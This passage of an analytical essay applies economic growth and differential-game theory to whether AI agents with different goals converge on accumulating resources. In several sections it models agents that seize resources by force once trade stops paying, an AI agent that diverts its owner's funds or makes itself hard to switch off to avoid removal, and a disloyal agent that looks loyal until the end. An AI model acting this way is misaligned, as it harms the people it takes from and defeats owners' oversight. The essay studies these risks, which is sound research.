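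The same reasoning applies to final-state problems. An agent that wants ships on the last day will get the most ships if it has the most money that day, and an agent that wants grain will get the most grain the same way. Suppose each starts with $100, cannot borrow, and can put its money into any of three assets. The table gives the factor by which money in each asset grows.

| Period | Copper | Timber | Machines |
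|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.20 |

Both agents should hold copper, then timber, then machines, and finish with $195. Holding only machines, the best single asset, would leave them with about $166. If a ship costs $5 on the last day and a tonne of grain $3, one agent buys 39 ships and the other buys 65 tonnes of grain.

The agents would agree even with only one period left, when both would hold machines. In the closed two-good economy, the planners' stocks still differed a good deal at that point. Trade also produces agreement when each good reproduces only itself, a case in which the planners never agreed without trade. With a market, a planner who wants the slower-growing good can accumulate the faster-growing one and exchange it.

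But the agents no longer have a ray to follow. Everything they own changes from one period to the next, and someone who knew every production process but not next year's prices could not predict what they would hold. Even the jumps depend on differences in returns that other traders would tend to eliminate. If everyone knew that copper was about to return 30%, they would bid up its price today until it returned no more than anything else. The agents would then have no reason to prefer any asset, and two agents with the same goal might hold completely different ones. They would still agree about opportunities that only they have, such as how to use their own land.

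Smith explains that under uncertainty, if investors can insure every risk by trading, their beliefs and preferences still don't affect which projects they choose, though they do affect which securities they hold. An agent that wants ships and fears a rise in their price might buy contracts for future delivery, which an agent that wants grain has no reason to do. An observer might therefore learn something about an agent's goal from its portfolio but nothing from the projects it runs.

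Fisher's result is more general than a turnpike theorem in one respect, because it covers people who want to consume different things at different times. But it doesn't imply that people who agree on how to get rich will keep their wealth. For example, a third landowner could borrow $9,110 against the mine and spend it all today.

### Prices that move

Fisher pointed out that borrowing and lending cannot change the income of society as a whole, since "there is no one outside to trade with". An agent that keeps growing therefore moves from Fisher's setting towards von Neumann's.

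Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, describe an early stage of this in a model of trading countries. Production in the model has no built-in diminishing returns. But each country specializes, so one that accumulates capital faster than average has to export more, which lowers the price of its exports. The lower price reduces the return on its capital and discourages further accumulation. If a country must quadruple the quantity it sells to double its revenue, and its output grows by 20% per period, what it can buy abroad grows by less than 10%.

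A growing AI agent that sold one product would face the same problem and have a reason to start making others, whatever its goal. The larger its share of the economy, the more its mix of goods would matter. If it came to own nearly everything, it would again be operating in a closed economy with a ray.

An agent's goals also become visible sooner when its own purchases raise prices. Suppose each ship costs $1 plus one cent for every ship the agent buys that period, unspent money grows by 10% per period, and the agent will have $600 in the last period if it buys nothing earlier. It gets 200 ships if it waits until then to buy them all, but about 253 if it buys 118 of them one period earlier. An agent that wants ships will therefore start buying them before the end, and the larger it is compared with the market, the earlier it has to start.

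### What money cannot buy

In a 1970 textbook quoted on the website Econlib, Jack Hirshleifer gave perfect competition and complete markets as the conditions for separation. Real markets are incomplete, and this matters in the loan market, among others. Puu and Ruiz (2008) note in *Investment decisions reconsidered* that Fisher and Hirshleifer thought separation was possible only if everyone could borrow and lend at a single interest rate.

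Even a small gap between borrowing and lending rates can upset the result, because the best use of land can then depend on when its owner wants to spend. In Fisher's example, at 4% interest, land is worth $11,300 if used for forestry, $11,250 for farming and $9,450 for mining. Suppose landowners can lend at 4% but must pay 5% to borrow. An owner who wants to spend everything now has to borrow, so he should choose mining. An owner who saves every dollar for a date a century away should choose forestry.

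Risks that nobody will insure have a similar effect. In Smith's example, a farmer trying a new seed can fix the price of the crop in advance but cannot insure against a poor yield, so two farmers with different attitudes to risk might reasonably choose differently. Smith proves that part of the separation still holds if an investor's willingness to take a given gamble does not change with wealth. The choice of project then depends on the investor's attitude to risk and beliefs about the uninsurable risks, but not on patience.

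In growth theory, a small open economy that could borrow freely for any kind of investment would not need to build up its capital gradually. Barro, Mankiw and Sala-i-Martin (1992), in *Capital Mobility in Neoclassical Models of Growth*, find that a model with free borrowing predicts much faster convergence than real economies show. The model fits the evidence if foreign debt can finance only part of a country's capital, even if that part is half or more. People's skills, for example, make poor collateral, so a country has to pay for education largely out of its own savings.

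How gradually an agent must grow therefore depends on what it cannot buy or borrow against. Part of the turnpike result returns if agents with different goals all need something that no one sells, such as a record of reliability, because they all have to spend time building it. But if no one sells the good that an agent wants at the end, money alone is not enough, and the agent has to prepare to make that good itself.

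Ownership can also be insecure. If an asset grows by a factor of 1.30 per period but has a 10% chance of being seized, its expected growth factor is only 1.17. An agent that maximizes its expected final wealth would prefer a safe asset that grows by a factor of 1.20. Agents with many different goals would share this preference, so insecurity makes their holdings more predictable than they are in Fisher's perfect market.

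### Taking without consent

Fisher's landowner gives something in return for everything he gets. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, drop this restriction. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every time step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources determine which actions are available, and actions can use up resources or yield new ones. The agent gives each region a score that depends only on its final state, and it picks the plan with the highest total. It therefore faces a final-state problem, though what it values is the state of the regions and not its own stocks. (Thorstad's restatement of the model adds up the scores from every time step instead.)

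The central definition is of a "cheap lunch", a sequence of actions in one region that always gives back the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels is meant to be an example, since the panels eventually return the energy used to make them. Suppose an agent does not care what happens to a region, and a cheap lunch there would supply enough resources for a plan elsewhere that beats anything the agent could do without outside resources. If the agent can also spare the resources the lunch requires, then every optimal plan extracts something from that region. By a further theorem, an agent that does care about the region still extracts something if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

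They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can erase a bit to gain one unit of energy, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose people live in a region of four 1s, and the agent wants 1s in another region that has four 0s. If it leaves the people's region alone, it has to erase two of the 0s to turn the other two into 1s, and it scores 2. If it erases the people's region, it gains enough energy to turn all four 0s into 1s, and it scores 4.

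Suppose the agent also values each 1 in the people's region at 0.3. Leaving the region alone then scores 3.2, which is still less than 4. At a value of 0.6, leaving it alone scores 4.4, and the people are safe, but only because their region is already arranged exactly as the agent likes. If the people preferred a mixture of 0s and 1s, the agent would erase or overwrite all the 0s except perhaps one.

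The theorem guarantees only that the agent will do something in the region that yields resources, and buying them from the people who live there would count. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that the agent will trade and cooperate as long as this brings in more resources than force or other means would. They use this prediction to answer Mark Waser's argument that cooperation is itself a convergent instrumental goal. They think he is right unless the machine is much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

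They also argue that the far greater supply of energy in space would not lead an AI agent to leave people alone. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it hold about 100 million more. If taking this energy yields a surplus, the agent has no reason to leave it behind just because there are richer supplies elsewhere. This argument assumes the agent can act in every region at once. An agent with limited time or attention would go to the richest source first, and might not get round to the others for a long time.

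### Trade against force

Suppose an agent gains 5 units per period by trading with its neighbours. It could instead use 30 units to seize resources worth 100, but the neighbours would never trade with it again. If it waits a period before seizing them, it gains another 5 units from trade but loses one period's growth on the net 70. Seizing them now therefore leaves it with more if its resources grow by more than about 7% per period.

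| Growth factor of the agent's resources | Growth lost by waiting one period | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 3.5 | Trade until the last day, then take |
| 1.10 | 7 | Take at once |
| 1.20 | 14 | Take at once |

Faster growth makes force more attractive, because resources in hand now are worth much more later. But if the gains from trade also grow, by 15% per period, even the agent with a growth factor of 1.20 does better to keep trading, provided its horizon is at least 28 periods.

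In none of these cases does the agent leave its neighbours alone on the last day, when it has no future trade to lose. Peaceful behaviour in the middle of a long horizon is therefore poor evidence about what an agent of this kind will do at the end. (A neighbour who saw this coming might arm in advance.)

The costs of force may be much higher than 30 units. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an agent's best expected result cannot get worse if it gains extra options at no cost and keeps its old ones. But it adds that acquiring resources can take time, change the environment or provoke a response, and that those costs might exceed the value of the resources. For example, if an agent with 1,000 units runs a 10% risk of losing everything by attacking, its expected loss is 100 units, more than the net gain of 70. A larger agent has more to lose but is probably less likely to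 be defeated.

An agent that steals may also lose its trade with everyone else. If other regions refused to trade with a known thief, and the agent lost a further 10 units per period as a result, then even with a growth factor of 1.20, waiting would gain it 15 units and lose it only 14. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave this out, because in their model a region's state changes only in response to what the agent does there, so attacking one region cannot make another stop trading. Their agent is also outside the world it acts on, so nobody can destroy it unless the modeller adds that possibility. They admit that the model can include other agents only if the first agent can predict the results of its actions wherever those others are.

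### Who sets the weights?

Thorstad finds the theorems about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. He compares such agents to himself grinding coffee beans, whose welfare matters little to him. But an argument about AI in general must also cover agents that care about people. He says the theorems show only that those agents will sometimes move resources from one place to another, as most decision-makers sometimes should. Disempowering humanity would require a far more extreme trade-off. The designers presumably choose how much weight the human region gets, and if they made it large, the agent would move resources towards people. They could also limit how much the agent can gain elsewhere, or have it estimate how likely people are to consider an action catastrophic and penalise the action accordingly.

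The argument has a gap because nothing in the mathematics implies that the weights will be low. But a large weight doesn't ensure that people benefit, as the universe of bits shows. An agent that cares a lot about a region will rearrange it, and people benefit only if the agent's idea of a good arrangement is close to theirs. Thorstad's last suggestion addresses this by making the agent consult human judgement, though the result then depends on how accurately the agent predicts that judgement.

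Growth makes the weights harder to get right. Thorstad (2026) identifies "rapid swamping" as one form of misalignment that could support the argument for catastrophe. In this form, an agent could value feasible achievements enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering people. A fixed weight can be swamped this way whenever the agent's opportunities elsewhere keep growing, just as the fixed concern for an old forest had little effect on a planner with a long horizon.

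Thorstad thinks no one has argued enough for such severe misalignment. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognize a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but only weak evidence about what an agent would do with the power to carry one out.

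### An agent that works for someone else

Unlike von Neumann's planner and Fisher's landowner, an AI agent working in a company uses money and computers that belong to its owner, who keeps the profits and can cut off the agent's access. If the agent had a goal of its own, the owner's growing wealth would be no use to it unless the agent could still direct that wealth on the last day.

Suppose such an agent manages an account that grows by 20% per period, and each period there is a 10% chance that the owner will remove the agent. The agent has a 12% chance of still having access after 20 periods. To the agent, the account's expected growth factor is 1.08, so it would rather hold the same amount where nobody could reach it, even if that amount grew by only 10% per period. It would have this preference whether it wanted ships or grain.

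The agent could also reduce its chance of being removed, either by working so well that the owner wants to keep it or by making itself difficult to switch off. The second method creates a conflict with the owner even if the agent never takes anything from anyone else.

If access to the account were certain to last, an agent that planned to divert the funds on the last day would make the same investments until then as a loyal one, so an observer could not tell them apart by their investment records. When the owner can end that access, the disloyal agent has a reason to seek control and the loyal one does not. Seeking control might reveal its disloyalty earlier.

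### Agreement without a common mix

Trade strengthens claim (a), that agents with different goals act alike, by removing the need for a long horizon. But the agents agree on how to become wealthy, from which an outsider can infer little about which resources they will hold. They also agree less as markets become less complete. A shared interest in wealth may still be enough for a comparison with AI, which concerns broad resources such as money and computing power.

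Claim (b), that agents accumulate, depends on when they want the results. Loans make it easier to grow, but also to spend future income now. An agent that cares about the last day will build up whatever wealth it expects to keep, while one whose owner takes all the profits may have little reason to build up any.

Claim (c), that accumulation sets agents against others, first becomes relevant here. Voluntary trade gives it little support, though a large buyer does raise prices for everyone else. Force gives it more support, and the danger then extends to agents with different goals, because the calculation of when to stop trading used growth rates, gains and costs, regardless of whether the agent wanted ships or grain. If one agent would gain by using force, so would another in the same position that cared equally little about the people it took from. But the theorem cannot show that an agent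 would gain by using force. That depends on how much stronger the agent is than the people it would take from, how much it would lose by ending trade, and how much it cares about them.

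## What happens when several optimizers accumulate at once?

In the last section, the agent traded with people or took things from them, but nobody else made long-term plans. If several agents accumulate at once, the best plan for each may depend on what the others do. How much this matters depends mainly on whether any of them is large enough to affect the rest.

### Many small owners

A market of many small owners can follow the same path as a planner because prices coordinate the owners' choices. At the prices in Radner's proof, the von Neumann ray breaks even and every other mix makes a loss. Owners who seek only profit therefore choose the ray, even if they know nothing about each other's plans.

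Two owners who want different goods and use the same inputs can both accumulate without making each other worse off. In the economy where total output is 2.4 times the square root of the product of the two inputs, suppose one owner has 90 units of good 1 and 10 of good 2, and another has the reverse. Working alone, each makes 72 units. If they swap 40 units of good 1 for 40 units of good 2, each has 50 units of both goods and makes 120. They can then stay on the ray until the last period, when one takes all her output as good 1 and the other takes hers as good 2.

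If owners take prices as given and can trade everything, including promises of future delivery, then the market's outcome is efficient, meaning that no rearrangement could make one owner better off without making another worse off. With convex technology and the usual assumptions about preferences, a planner would choose the same outcome if she maximized a weighted sum of the owners' utilities, giving richer owners more weight. A turnpike theorem that holds for this planner's choices therefore also holds for the market's outcome.

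In 1982, Truman Bewley showed that production and consumption in an economy of many consumers and firms converge to a stationary equilibrium if all the consumers discount the future at the same, sufficiently low rate. Jeffrey Coles later extended the theory to constant returns and to consumers who differ in patience. As with Ramsey's planners, preferences help determine the turnpike, so an economy whose rich people love ships will have more shipyards than one whose rich people love bread. The theorem does not predict who will own what. One owner might hold all the ore and another all the power stations, even though the economy as a whole has the predicted mix.

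Unequal patience changes who owns the capital. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth, earn the same return and value every doubling of consumption equally, but one discounts the future at 2% a year and the other at 5%. The patient owner spends about 2% of her wealth each year and the impatient one spends nearly 5%. The patient owner holds 81% of their combined wealth after 50 years, 95% after 100 and 99.7% after 200.

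Robert Becker proved a result of this kind in 1980, confirming a conjecture of Ramsey's. In Becker's model, households also earn wages and cannot borrow against them. In the steady state, the return on capital equals the discount rate of the most patient household. That return is too low to persuade the other households to hold capital, so the most patient household owns all of it and the others live on their wages. In an economy like Binder's, where machines do all the work, the other households would have no wages to live on.

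An agent that cares only about the last day does not want to consume before then, so it is at least as patient as any other owner. If it earned the same return as people who spend some of their wealth, its share of the total would rise without any theft. This somewhat supports claim (c), that accumulation sets agents against others, though the people whose share shrinks chose to spend their wealth.

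### A few large rivals

Agents that are large enough to affect each other's profits cannot treat prices as given. Economists then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The setting is a differential game, a game in continuous time in which players' choices change stocks that affect all their payoffs. In the simplest version, each player uses an open-loop strategy, a plan fixed at the start as a function of time only. (Feedback strategies, which respond to the current stocks, can lead to different results.)

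Fershtman and Muller (1984), in *Capital Accumulation Games of Infinite Duration*, study a game of this kind between two firms. Firm i has a capital stock Kᵢ, which grows through investment Iᵢ and wears out at rate δᵢ:

rate of change of Kᵢ = Iᵢ − δᵢKᵢ.

The firm chooses its investment over time to maximize

∫ e^(−rt) [πᵢ(K₁, K₂) − Cᵢ(Iᵢ)] dt,

where r is the discount rate, πᵢ is the profit that the two stocks yield, and Cᵢ is the cost of investing. The capital might be durable goods that the firm rents out, or goodwill that it builds up by advertising.

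They assume that a firm's profit rises with its own capital, though by less for each extra unit, and falls with its rival's. Investment has an upper limit, and each extra unit costs more than the last, starting from almost nothing. Several derivatives must also stay within bounds. Finally, each firm's marginal profit, the extra profit from another unit of its own capital, can respond to both firms' capital stocks. The product of the two firms' sensitivities to their own stocks must be larger than the product of their sensitivities to each other's.

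Under these assumptions there is exactly one pair of stocks at which both firms can rest in equilibrium. At that point, each firm satisfies

(r + δᵢ) × Cᵢ′(δᵢKᵢ) = ∂πᵢ/∂Kᵢ.

The left side is the yearly interest and replacement cost of holding one more unit of capital. The right side is the profit that unit earns each year.

Fershtman and Muller prove that, from any starting stocks, the game has an equilibrium that converges to this point. A firm has one best path for each path that a rival's capital might take, and if the rival's stock settles at its stationary level, the firm's best path settles too. This lets them consider only converging paths, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium among those. The proof doesn't exclude other equilibria that fail to converge. If the game has a fixed last day, the stocks never settle permanently.

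Their later paper, *Turnpike properties of capital accumulation games* (1986), deals with both gaps. It gives conditions under which every equilibrium of the infinite game converges to the stationary point. It also gives conditions under which the equilibrium of a finite game stays within any chosen distance of that point, except during an initial period when the firms build up capital and a final period when they prepare for the end of the game.

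### A duopoly

Suppose each unit of capital earns 12 minus the two firms' total stock, so firm 1's profit is K₁(12 − K₁ − K₂) a year. Investing costs I²/2, capital wears out at 10% a year, and the discount rate is 5%. Another unit of capital raises firm 1's profit by 12 − 2K₁ − K₂. Since the firms are identical, the stationary condition becomes

0.15 × 0.1K = 12 − 3K,

which gives 3.98 units each. (With very large stocks, extra capital would reduce a firm's own profit, contrary to one of the assumptions, but the game is simple enough to solve directly.)

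The firms approach this point quickly even if one starts far ahead.

| Years from the start | Firm 1's stock | Firm 2's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 4.14 | 3.72 |
| 3 | 4.05 | 3.89 |
| 5 | 3.99 | 3.97 |

If one owner controlled both firms, she would also count the loss that each firm's capital causes the other. An extra unit at firm 1 lowers the earnings of every unit at firm 2 by 1, so the right side of the condition becomes 12 − 4K. She would hold only 2.99 units in each firm. After investment costs, each firm would earn about 18.0 a year, compared with 16.0 under rivalry. So there is still a turnpike with two rivals, but each holds a third more capital than a single owner would want.

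Each firm's accumulation of capital reduces what the other can earn from its own. This differs from the conflict over resources in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, because neither firm takes anything from the other or could be said to want the other's capital.

Binder argued that competition would push countries to reinvest more. The duopoly supplies a mechanism that his example lacked, but the rivals' extra investment leads to a higher fixed level of capital rather than lasting growth, because each additional unit of capital is worth less than the last.

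Rivalry can also lower accumulation. Suppose one firm's capital helps the other, as when both use the same roads or learn from each other's research, and let firm 1's profit be K₁(12 − K₁ + K₂/2). Independent firms would hold 7.92 units each, while a joint owner would hold 11.82 in each firm, because she would count the benefit to both. Players who ignore their effect on each other accumulate more than a joint owner would if their stocks harm the other players, and less if their stocks help them.

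The turnpike property can survive when there are more players. Takahashi and Dockner (1993), in *Turnpike Properties and Comparative Dynamics of General Capital Accumulation Games*, prove that equilibrium paths converge to a unique steady state if the matrix of second derivatives of profits meets a certain condition. This matrix shows how each player's marginal profit responds to every player's stock. In the duopoly, its entries are −2 for a firm's own stock and −1 for its rival's. If more firms of the same kind entered the market, the gaps between their capital stocks would close as fast as before, and total capital would approach its long-run level faster.

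### Final payoffs fade, but payoffs along the way do not

In Fershtman and Muller's game the firms want profit throughout, so the turnpike belongs to the same family as Ramsey's. We can test goal-independence by giving the firms different goals for the last day. Suppose firm 1 then receives 1 for every unit of capital it still has, while firm 2 receives nothing. If the horizon is long enough that the starting stocks no longer matter, the firms hold the following amounts.

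| Years before the end | Firm 1's stock | Firm 2's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.48 | 3.59 |
| 1 | 4.15 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 4.04 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| 5 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

Five years before the end, an observer could not tell from the two firms' stocks which one cares about the last day. If firm 1 instead received the same extra payment every year, it would hold about 4.64 units and firm 2 about 3.65 for most of the horizon, however long it was.

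Sun, Wu and Yuan (2026), in *Turnpike Property of Nonzero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, prove a general version of this for games in which stocks change linearly and costs are quadratic. They find the turnpike by solving a static problem. Each player minimizes its cost per unit of time, given the other's action, subject to the stocks standing still. Final payoffs do not appear in this problem. For a horizon T, the equilibrium's distance from the turnpike at time t is at most

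K × (e^(−λt) + e^(−λ(T − t))),

where K and λ do not depend on T. If λ were 1 per year, the distance ten years from either end would be less than a ten-thousandth of K.

Their theorem requires the quadratic part of each player's costs from the stocks to be nonnegative, both along the way and at the end, and each player's own actions to be costly. It also requires a unique equilibrium at every horizon, with a single bound that holds across all horizons. The last condition concerns the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the dynamics and the costs. With two players, a third of them must have positive real parts and the rest must have negative real parts.

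One of their examples shows why zero eigenvalues are a problem. Two players with the same costs can both push on a stock that does not decay. The stock stays constant only if their efforts add up to a fixed amount, but the static problem does not determine how much each player contributes. It has infinitely many solutions, so an observer cannot use it to predict what either player will do.

Cohen and Zitridis (2026), in *Turnpike Estimates and Limiting Behavior for N-Player Differential Games Under Displacement Monotonicity*, allow costs that are not quadratic, random shocks, and any number of players who may all be different. Their main condition, displacement monotonicity, compares two arrangements of everybody's stocks. For each player, multiply the change in its own stock by the change in the marginal cost of that stock, then add up the results. The total must never be negative. In the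 duopoly, where lost profit counts as a cost, changes of a and b in the two stocks give a² + b² + (a + b)², so the condition holds. (Their theorem also requires strongly convex costs and has no discounting.)

In their model, the players' long-run behavior does not depend on final costs. Final costs change each player's total cost, but this change approaches a fixed amount as the horizon grows. This independence from final costs is the closest these games come to the classical theorem's claim about planners who want ships or grain. It supports claim (a), that agents with different goals act alike, for agents whose goals differ only in what they want at the end.

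The final costs must also satisfy displacement monotonicity, and some goals that matter for AI would violate it. One example is a prize for whichever agent has the most capital on the last day. A slight lead would win the whole prize, so the value of extra capital would jump at the point where the agents are equal. The theorem does not show how early a race for such a prize would begin.

The right final payoffs can also keep players on the turnpike until the last day. Hall, Dörfler and Faulwasser (2025) design such payoffs in *System-Theoretic Analysis of Dynamic Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*. In the duopoly, a firm that expected nothing for its final stock would let it run down. Paying each firm about 0.40 for every unit it has at the end would prevent this, because the last unit of steady investment costs that much.

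### Shared limits and large groups

Hall and colleagues study agents who also share constraints, such as the capacity of a power grid. Their proof resembles Radner's. They add up the agents' costs, adjust the total for a stored quantity that works somewhat like the value of stocks, and assume that each period away from the steady state then carries a minimum penalty. If the equilibrium path's total cost also exceeds the steady state's by no more than a fixed amount, the number of periods away from the steady state has a bound that does not depend on the horizon.

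With a single planner, the penalty could apply to every feasible path, but with rivals it can apply only to equilibrium paths, because the steady state of a game is usually not the best one for the group. In the duopoly, a year at 2.99 units each would count as a gain in the firms' combined profit, even though it is away from the turnpike. Neither firm would choose to stay there, since each could earn more by expanding alone. Hall and colleagues argue that the penalty could apply to all paths only if all the agents had the same costs, up to a constant.

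Cohen and Jian (2025) prove in *Turnpike Properties in Linear Quadratic Gaussian N-Player Differential Games* that the time spent away from the turnpike need not grow with the number of players. If it did grow, thousands of agents might spend the whole horizon adjusting to each other. In their game, each player observes only its own state, which follows linear dynamics with random shocks, and starting states are normally distributed. The players' effects on each other's costs must satisfy a condition that roughly limits their strength. If the costs and dynamics also stay within the same bounds for every group size, the rate of approach to the turnpike does not depend on the number of players.

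That result concerns the squared distance from the turnpike, averaged over players. One agent in 10,000 could be very far from the turnpike while the average stayed small. This would hardly matter for predicting total demand for energy or chips, but it would matter to someone worried about a single unusual agent.

### More than one turnpike

The guarantees weaken if players respond more to each other than to their own stocks. Suppose each unit of a firm's capital lowers its rival's earnings per unit three times as much as its own, so firm 1's profit is K₁(12 − K₁ − 3K₂). This violates both displacement monotonicity and Fershtman and Muller's condition on marginal profits. There is still a stationary equilibrium in which each firm holds 2.39 units, but there are two others in which one firm holds 5.96 units and the other holds none, because any capital the excluded firm built would lose money.

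If the firms start with unequal stocks, no equilibrium path leads to the equal division, so a small initial difference can have a permanent effect. The same can happen near a threshold stock under increasing returns, but here each firm faces diminishing returns to its own capital.

*The local turnpike property in Mean Field Control and Games* (Cirant and De Bernardi, 2025) examines a similar problem in mean-field games, which describe a very large population of identical players, each too small to affect the others on its own. Each player's costs depend on how the population is distributed. If players prefer to avoid crowds, the game usually has a single turnpike. If they prefer to be where others are, as when everyone wants to use the most popular technical standard, several stationary states may exist.

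They prove that a stationary state can still attract equilibria that begin and end near it, so the turnpike is local. The state must pass a stability test, the discount rate must be small enough, and the starting distribution and final payoffs must be close to those of the stationary state. Under these conditions, in the version they prove in full, where positions wrap around like points on a circle, at least one equilibrium stays close to the stationary state for most of the horizon. They point out that other equilibria with the same start and final payoffs may not. A population can begin and end near one stationary state but spend half the horizon near another.

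Goal-independence is much weaker in this case. Two populations might settle on different standards even if they have the same final payoffs. An observer who knew the technology and everyone's goals would still need to know which equilibrium the players expected each other to follow.

### Are copies of one AI system one optimizer or many?

These results apply once the players are specified, but with AI systems it is not obvious what counts as a separate player. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Suppose the duopoly's market has several firms, each run by a copy of the same model. The table compares copies that each maximize their own firm's profit with copies that all maximize the combined profit.

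| Copies | Total capital if each maximizes its own profit | Total capital if all maximize combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.96 | 5.96 |
| 2 | 7.96 | 5.98 |
| 10 | 10.89 | 6.00 |
| 100 | 11.88 | 6.00 |

The number of copies matters a great deal if they have separate goals but hardly at all if they share one. In this market, copies that share a goal do not need to communicate, because their Nash equilibrium is what a single owner would choose. The combined profit has a single peak, so if no copy can increase it by changing its own plan, no group of copies can either.

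Under increasing returns, copies that share a goal may still fail to act as one optimizer. Route A in the earlier example required at least 100 units of equipment. If two copies had 50 units each, neither could start the route alone, and keeping their equipment separate would be a Nash equilibrium even if pooling it would serve their goal better. To pool it, they would have to communicate or reason their way to the same plan.

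Identical copies can have different goals. Copies that each want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible share a goal, but copies that each want to control as many resources as possible are rivals, because each wants a different agent to be in control. Copies that faithfully serve different companies would also be rivals, like two lawyers from the same firm who represent opposite sides.

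Copies that coordinate may accumulate less than rivals would. In the market above, ten copies that shared a goal would hold little more than half as much capital as ten rivals. With less capital available, they would rent out each unit for about 6.0 instead of 1.1. Their combined profit before investment costs would be about three times as high, and their customers would be worse off.

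## What happens when rivals react, or draw on the same stock?

The two firms in the duopoly used open-loop strategies, but real rivals watch each other. With feedback strategies, each firm bases its actions on the current stocks, so a firm also invests to influence what its rival will build later.

### Building capital to discourage a rival

In the duopoly, each unit of capital earned 12 minus the two firms' total stock. Suppose each firm now sets its investment by a linear rule based on both stocks. In equilibrium, an extra unit of capital at firm 1 leads firm 2 to invest about 0.39 fewer units a year. Firm 1 gains from this, so it builds more than it would if firm 2's plan were fixed. Firm 2 does the same, so both end up with more capital and less profit.

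| How the firms decide | Capital per firm | Yearly profit per firm after investment costs |
|---|---|---|
| One owner controls both | 2.99 | 18.0 |
| Each fixes a plan at the start | 3.98 | 16.0 |
| Each responds to current stocks | 4.41 | 13.9 |

When each firm holds 4.41 units of capital, its last unit lowers its own earnings by about 1.2 a year and is worth having only because it holds back the rival. If each firm's capital instead helps the other, as in the earlier example of shared roads or research, investment by one encourages investment by the other. Their holdings then rise from 7.92 to 8.27 units each, slightly closer to the 11.82 that a joint owner would choose.

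Feedback moves the turnpike here but does not remove it. Any gap between the firms' stocks still shrinks by more than half every year.

Fershtman and Kamien (1987), in *Dynamic Duopolistic Competition with Sticky Prices*, found a similar shift in a market where two firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts gradually. A firm that produces more pushes the price down, and its rival responds to the lower price by producing less. This gives each firm a reason to produce more than it would if its rival's plan were fixed.

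The difference remains even as price adjustment becomes almost immediate. With fixed plans, the long-run price approaches the one in the textbook Cournot model, where firms choose their outputs once and simultaneously, but with feedback it approaches a lower price. Suppose the price eventually settles at 12 minus total output, and producing q units costs a firm q²/2. The Cournot price is then 6, while the feedback price approaches about 5.24. A later technical note, also titled *Dynamic Duopolistic Competition with Sticky Prices*, attributes this lasting gap to the kind of limit that continuous-time models allow. If that is right, we can learn little from the gap about markets where prices adjust almost at once, though feedback still matters where they adjust slowly.

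Fershtman and Kamien's *Turnpike Properties in a Finite-Horizon Differential Game* (1990) matters more for the turnpike. It gives the same duopoly a fixed end date and solves for the feedback equilibrium. It identifies two equilibrium price paths, and both stay close to the stationary price of the infinite-horizon game except for some time at the start and the end.

A turnpike can exist even when players' interests are completely opposed. Zaslavski's *The Turnpike Property for Dynamic Discrete Time Zero-Sum Games* studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For all but exceptional cost functions, players whose strategies are approximately in equilibrium spend almost all their time near one stationary pair of strategies.

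### Many equilibria from the same facts

Feedback is another reason rivals' goals and technology may not determine where they settle. A feedback rule specifies what a player would do at every possible stock, including stocks the players never reach. Plans for those unreached stocks work like promises or threats, and different plans can keep the same rivals on different paths.

Suppose two players share a stock of 120 units. Whatever they leave grows by 20% each period, up to a maximum of 120. They value every unit they take equally, and their discount factor is 0.96, so a unit next period is worth 0.96 units now. If together they try to take more than the stock, they split it evenly. The three rules below depend only on the current stock, and each is an equilibrium if both players follow it.

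| Rule for each player | What happens | Value to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Take 10 if the stock is 120, and everything possible if it is lower | The stock returns to 120 forever | 250 |
| Take half of everything above 50 if the stock is at least 60, and everything possible if it is lower | The stock falls to 60 and stays there | 155 |
| Always take everything possible | The stock is gone after one period | 60 |

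Under the first rule, a player who cheated could take 110 units at once but would give up a stream worth 250. Under the last rule, a player gains nothing by holding back, because the other player takes whatever is left.

*Analysis of Nash equilibria in a class of capital accumulation games* (Sorger, Dockner and Long, 1997) belongs to a literature on how to choose among feedback equilibria. A fixed last day can determine the choice. In the example, both players take everything on the last day, so each can expect to get only half of whatever they leave the day before. A unit left behind is then worth 0.96 × 1.2 ÷ 2, or about 0.58 units, to the player who leaves it. Both therefore take everything the day before as well, and the same argument applies to every earlier day, so only the last of the three rules is still an equilibrium.

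### The fish war

The most famous model of a shared stock, Levhari and Mirman's *The Great Fish War* (1980), is less extreme. Two countries catch fish from one population, and each chooses its catch based on the current stock, not on how the other has behaved in the past.

In this example, the fish stock is expressed as a fraction of the population that would exist without fishing, and next year's stock is the square root of what the countries leave this year. If they leave 0.25, the stock recovers to 0.5. Each country's utility is the logarithm of its catch, so a 1% larger catch always adds the same utility. The discount factor is again 0.96.

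To decide how much to leave, a country needs to know what a larger stock is worth. If the stock is 1% larger and everyone keeps catching the same shares of it, this year's catch is 1% larger, next year's is 0.5% larger, the following year's is 0.25% larger, and so on. After discounting, the total is worth

1 + 0.48 + 0.48² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.48) = 1.923

times as much as a 1% larger catch this year alone. Leaving 1% more fish raises next year's stock by only 0.5%, and next year counts for 0.96 as much, so it is worth 0.96 × 0.5 × 1.923, or 0.923.

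A joint owner who leaves a share k of the stock catches 1 − k, and chooses k to maximize

ln(1 − k) + 0.923 ln k.

Setting the derivative to zero gives k = 0.923 × (1 − k), so k is 0.48 and the joint owner leaves 48% of the fish.

With two rivals, a country that catches a share a while the other catches b maximizes

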